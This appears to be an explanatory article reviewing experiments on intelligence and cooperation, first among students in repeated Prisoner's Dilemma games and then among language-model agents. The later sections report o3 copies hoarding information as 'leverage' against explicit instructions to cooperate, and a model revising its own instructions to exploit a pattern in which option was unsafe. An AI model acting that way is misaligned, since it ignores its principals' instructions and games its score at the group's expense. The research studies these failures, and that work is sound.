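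Small differences of this kind can add up over several rounds. If each player has a 2% chance of making a mistake in any round, two players have about an 85% chance of getting through four rounds without one. If each player's chance of a mistake is 10%, that falls to about 43%.

Uncooperative partners don't fully explain why the lower-scoring players defected. In their last five games, these players would have earned 28% more by cooperating conditionally than by always defecting, yet the researchers estimate that they used the always-defect strategy 44% of the time. The higher-scoring players also got more practice because they completed more rounds in the time available. But at the same level of experience, the always-defect strategy was still about twice as common in the lower-scoring group (43% compared with 21%).

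Intelligence seems to have helped these players achieve their goals without changing the goals themselves. The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first round, before they had learned anything about their partners. Afterwards, similar shares of each group said they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, helped cooperation start, but intelligence did more to sustain it. When the researchers sorted students by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference later became small. Conscientious students cooperated less, apparently because some of them were cautious about relying on a stranger.

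### Games in which intelligence made little difference

The researchers also tried games with different incentives. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each get 48 if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 25. In the Battle of the Sexes, one player gets 48 and the other 25 if they choose different actions, and both get nothing if they choose the same one, so a fair pair will take turns getting the 48. In a third game, both players can compromise and get 48 each, but either can try for 52, which would leave the other with less.

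| Game | Chance of another round | Higher-scoring group compared with lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 75% | 80–90% cooperation compared with about 40% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 50% | Similar, low cooperation, apart from one session |
| Stag Hunt | 75% | Both soon cooperated and kept doing so |
| Battle of the Sexes | 75% | Similar payoffs, but more taking of turns |
| Game with a compromise | 75% | More frequent compromise |

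In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner is hunting the stag can only lose by switching to the hare, so there is no temptation to switch. Players with lower intelligence scores cooperated as reliably as the others in this game. They did worse than the others in games where breaking an agreement brought a small immediate gain and a larger later loss. This supports the idea that intelligence helps people cooperate by helping them act on their long-term interests.

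The result for the shorter Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to interpret. It might seem that the advantage vanished because cooperation no longer paid, but by the rule for repeated games given earlier, players with these payoffs can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least

(50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08.

A 50% chance of another round is far above this, but trusting a stranger is riskier at 50% than at 75%. Suppose some players always defect and the rest cooperate until their partner defects. When the chance of another round is 75%, a player does better by cooperating if more than about 16% of the others are conditional cooperators. When it is 50%, the figure rises to about 38%.

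The more intelligent players could reach a good outcome in both games, but in the shorter one they needed more confidence in each other to do so. In one of the four higher-scoring sessions, cooperation increased over time. In the other three, it declined or stayed roughly level. Intelligence didn't make these players cooperate unconditionally or reliably get them to the better outcome. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) call these players' cooperation "payoff sensitive and not automatic" in another account of this work, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

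### Mixing players of different intelligence

Less intelligent players gain from more intelligent partners. In the 2016 study, cooperation was about 14% lower in the lower-scoring sessions than in sessions that mixed students of all scores, so each player earned about 3.5 fewer points a round. More intelligent players were, if anything, quicker to punish defectors, which may have taught their partners that defecting left them worse off.

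Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, again found more cooperation and higher average earnings when players of higher and lower intelligence played together than when they played separately. But the more intelligent players earned less in mixed groups than among themselves, so they would have a reason to exclude the others if they could choose their partners.

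Knowing how intelligent a partner is can reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a version of the Battle of the Sexes where the two prizes were fairly similar, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, which disrupted coordination.

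These results suggest that very intelligent machines may not cooperate with people, even though intelligent people cooperate with each other. An agent has less reason to rely on a partner it expects to make mistakes. The gap in these experiments was only between university students.

### Changing the reward instead of the players

When people play a Prisoner's Dilemma only once, they can't lose future trade by defecting. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports the finding in its title from an experiment that tested the idea that intelligent people more readily grasp the features of the game that make defection rational, such as anonymity.

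But intelligent people don't always behave more selfishly when they play only once. Proto and his co-authors describe a 2009 study by Burks and others in which people with higher IQ scores sent a stranger more money in a trust game. When they responded, they gave more to people who had been generous and less to those who hadn't.

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the effect of payoffs, not intelligence, on cooperation. Each person played once, in one of four versions of the game that differed only in how much the players got if both cooperated. The share of people who cooperated rose with each increase in this payoff, from 23% at the lowest to 60% at the highest.

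This is a large effect. If Jones's figures of 5% to 8% are percentage points, an equal increase would require a school's average SAT score to be 460 to 740 points higher. The comparison is rough because Jones studied repeated games.

A purely selfish player who understood the game would defect in all four versions, so the result depends on what people care about or what they expect. In Hashidate's model, a player adds α times the other's payoff to its own, and a larger reward for mutual cooperation could make more players cooperate. If mutual cooperation in the first section's game paid 4 instead of 3, a player would need an α above only 1/4, instead of 2/3, to prefer cooperating whatever the other does. Players with an α between those values would switch to cooperating without becoming kinder or more intelligent.

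People's expectations about others can matter as much for cooperation as their kindness. Charness and his co-authors found that people's guesses about how many others would cooperate were close to the actual rates. Suppose two players each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player with an α of 0.5 values the other player's payoff half as much as her own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 to her and defecting is worth 5. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 3. She should therefore cooperate only if she thinks the chance that the other player will cooperate is more than one in three. A group of people exactly like her could all cooperate or all defect, and either outcome would match what they expected.

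### AI models that could help each other for free

Researchers can use many copies of a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, as identical players. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of one model a simple office job for 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. The copies could look up who had each piece, ask for it, send pieces to others and hand in finished tasks.

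Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. A completed task earned $10,000 in simulated revenue for the agent that handed it in, so under the rules a sender neither gained nor lost by helping. This is the borderline case described earlier, where whether an agent helps depends on its attitude towards others. But the researchers also told every agent to cooperate and to maximize the whole group's revenue, so an agent that followed instructions would send whatever others asked for.

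A simple program that always asked, sent and handed in on time completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, completed 161, or 79% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17%), while the less capable o3-mini, also from OpenAI, completed 103 (50%).

The researchers compared each model's performance with its score on a public chatbot ranking, which they used as a measure of general capability. The correlation was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If capability and performance were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 71% of the time.

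That is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. But the contrast between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can do much worse in a group, even when every model has the same instruction.

### Separating unwillingness from incompetence

A group might fail because its members won't help or because they don't know how to do the job. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so a willing group should have done well. In the other, it answered every request truthfully, so a group could do well even if its members would not have helped each other. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of what the simple program achieved:

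| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently helped when asked but was bad at asking for help. The model o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't have to rely on copies of itself for answers, but very badly when it did. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly failed to cooperate.

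The notes that agents wrote to themselves before acting support this conclusion for o3. In about 39% of its notes, o3 mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. One copy of o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and bargaining only slowed the group down.

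Some of this may still have been confusion. Another instance of o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could "retain what I need", but senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, so it didn't need to hold anything back. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' notes may be rationalizations of their choices rather than causes of them.

### The puzzle of o3-mini

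The evidence against o3-mini is much weaker. When nothing was automated, it answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained the kind of reasoning common in o3's. Yet automating its requests reduced its output from 50% of the optimum to 17%. This drop suggests that the agents were unwilling to help, since more requests should otherwise have led to more finished tasks, but unwilling agents should not have answered nearly every request before.

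The way the researchers measured replies may be part of the answer. They divided the number of truthful pieces sent, including pieces nobody had asked for, by the number of requests. An agent that ignores one of two requests but sends one extra piece therefore has a reply rate of 100%. The paper also gives a different reply rate, 70.5%, for what appear to be the same runs and doesn't explain the difference.

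The agents may also have had trouble handling so many requests. With requests automated, o3-mini's reply rate was still 76.5%, but it handed in only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, compared with 95% before. Unwillingness to share can't explain that drop, because an agent with all four pieces needs nothing from the others. So automating requests, which should have isolated willingness to share, also seems to have made the job harder. Something similar may have affected o3, which handed in fewer than half of its ready tasks in that condition but all of them when the system handled replies.

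### Small payments and clearer instructions

Yadav and colleagues then paid senders $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each truthful piece of information they shared. With the payment, o3 completed 100 tasks instead of 34, and GPT-5-mini completed about 75% more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, changed little. The payment let senders gain from sharing, which had previously benefited only the recipient, and didn't require them to become more capable.

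Instructions also helped when the payoffs stayed the same. The researchers told the agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and hand in tasks as soon as possible. GPT-5-mini's output doubled, and o3's rose by 83%. The models may have failed at first partly because they didn't identify what "cooperate" required. Even with payments, o3 reached only about half of the optimum.

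The researchers hid information about other agents' earnings and also removed public messages and the agents' memory of their own notes. Output rose by 29% for o3-mini but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rise might mean that comparing earnings had made o3-mini's copies competitive, but it's hard to know which change mattered.

The ten copies of o3 apparently didn't use superrational reasoning, even though they were about as similar as separate players can be. Each could have reasoned that if it withheld information, the others probably would too. In the instructions they published, the researchers didn't tell the players that they were copies of the same model.

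### When helping has a price

According to Yadav and colleagues' review, most earlier experiments on language models used games in which players have to give something up to help others. In GovSim, a simulation of communities sharing limited resources that Piatti and others built in 2024, models used those resources more sustainably after a prompt to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita and others found that models trained to reason before answering contributed less to public goods and relied more on other players' contributions. If a model is trying to earn as much as possible for itself, better reasoning should make it more likely to notice that it can benefit without contributing.

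In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, in July 2026. Each of two agents had to choose between several options, one of which was unsafe. Only the other agent could find out which one, and it had to pay a fee and give up a reward for its own work to do so.

In one version, the partner follows a script, so the team succeeds if the tested model helps and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 in total, and the experiment varies the helper's share. To help, the model must give up its own work, worth 0.35, and pay a fee. When the fee is 0.10, helping costs 0.45, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff should help when its share is above 45%. With a 30% share, it loses 0.15 by helping, although the team as a whole gains 0.55.

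Three models followed this boundary closely. The table shows how often they helped when doing so would have left them slightly worse off, no better or worse off, or slightly better off:

| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

All three models answered at least 99.7% of the questions about the payoffs correctly. But when helping made no difference to their own payoff, Opus always helped and Nemotron almost never did, so their understanding of the game doesn't explain this difference.

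Fable also understood the payoffs perfectly, but it helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off. Its stated reason was sometimes to prevent the other agent from making an unsafe choice. Opus helped in 46% of such cases, but in only 15% of those where it stood to lose 0.05, so it must have helped more often in some cases where it stood to lose more. A simple concern for its own payoff can't explain that pattern.

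These attitudes changed with the setting. When two copies of Fable played the full game without a script, they bought the safety information only 56% of the time even when the fee was zero, and never when it was 0.40. In the full game, Sol helped 99% of the time at a fee of 0.15 but only 4% of the time at 0.40. Because a model that looked selfless in one version looked selfish in another, inferring a model's final goals from one such game is risky.

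### Success without cooperation

A team can also do better by cooperating less. Malenfant let another model, Muse Spark 1.1, repeatedly revise its own instructions to improve its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%.

The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so the agents no longer needed each other's help and had no reason to cooperate. When Malenfant broke this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

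Malenfant then used a training method that gave agents credit only when the information they bought improved the result. This method selected for helping as well as success, while the earlier one selected only for success. Muse and Opus learned to buy the information, pass it on and use it successfully, whatever pattern the unsafe options followed.

### From these players to arbitrary agents

The students had much more in common with one another than agents with arbitrary goals would, and so did the language models. The students shared human motives and were all playing for money. The language models learned from human writing, and in Yadav and colleagues' experiment they had the same instruction. When o3 treated information as a bargaining chip, it may have been imitating human negotiators, which would reflect its training rather than intelligence in general.

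Researchers have more control over preferences when they train agents from scratch. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained simple agents to collect apples in a video game. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river, but an agent earns nothing while cleaning, so each does best when the others clean. In a second game, agents that pick apples too quickly can stop them from growing back.

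Some agents learned only from their own rewards. Others used the same kind of neural network but learned from a formula that also counted the other agents' rewards and favored equality. For example, if two agents' rewards count equally, one setting of the formula makes rewards of 5 and 5 worth 5, but rewards of 8 and 2 worth only 3.2. The agents trained with the formula cooperated more, collected more reward in total and shared it more evenly.

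Changing what agents wanted changed how much they cooperated, even without a more powerful network. But the researchers chose those preferences to encourage cooperation, and every agent in a group had the same kind. A more direct test of whether intelligence leads to cooperation would compare weaker and stronger agents given the same pairs of unrelated goals, and include some cases in which one agent could take what it wanted from the other.
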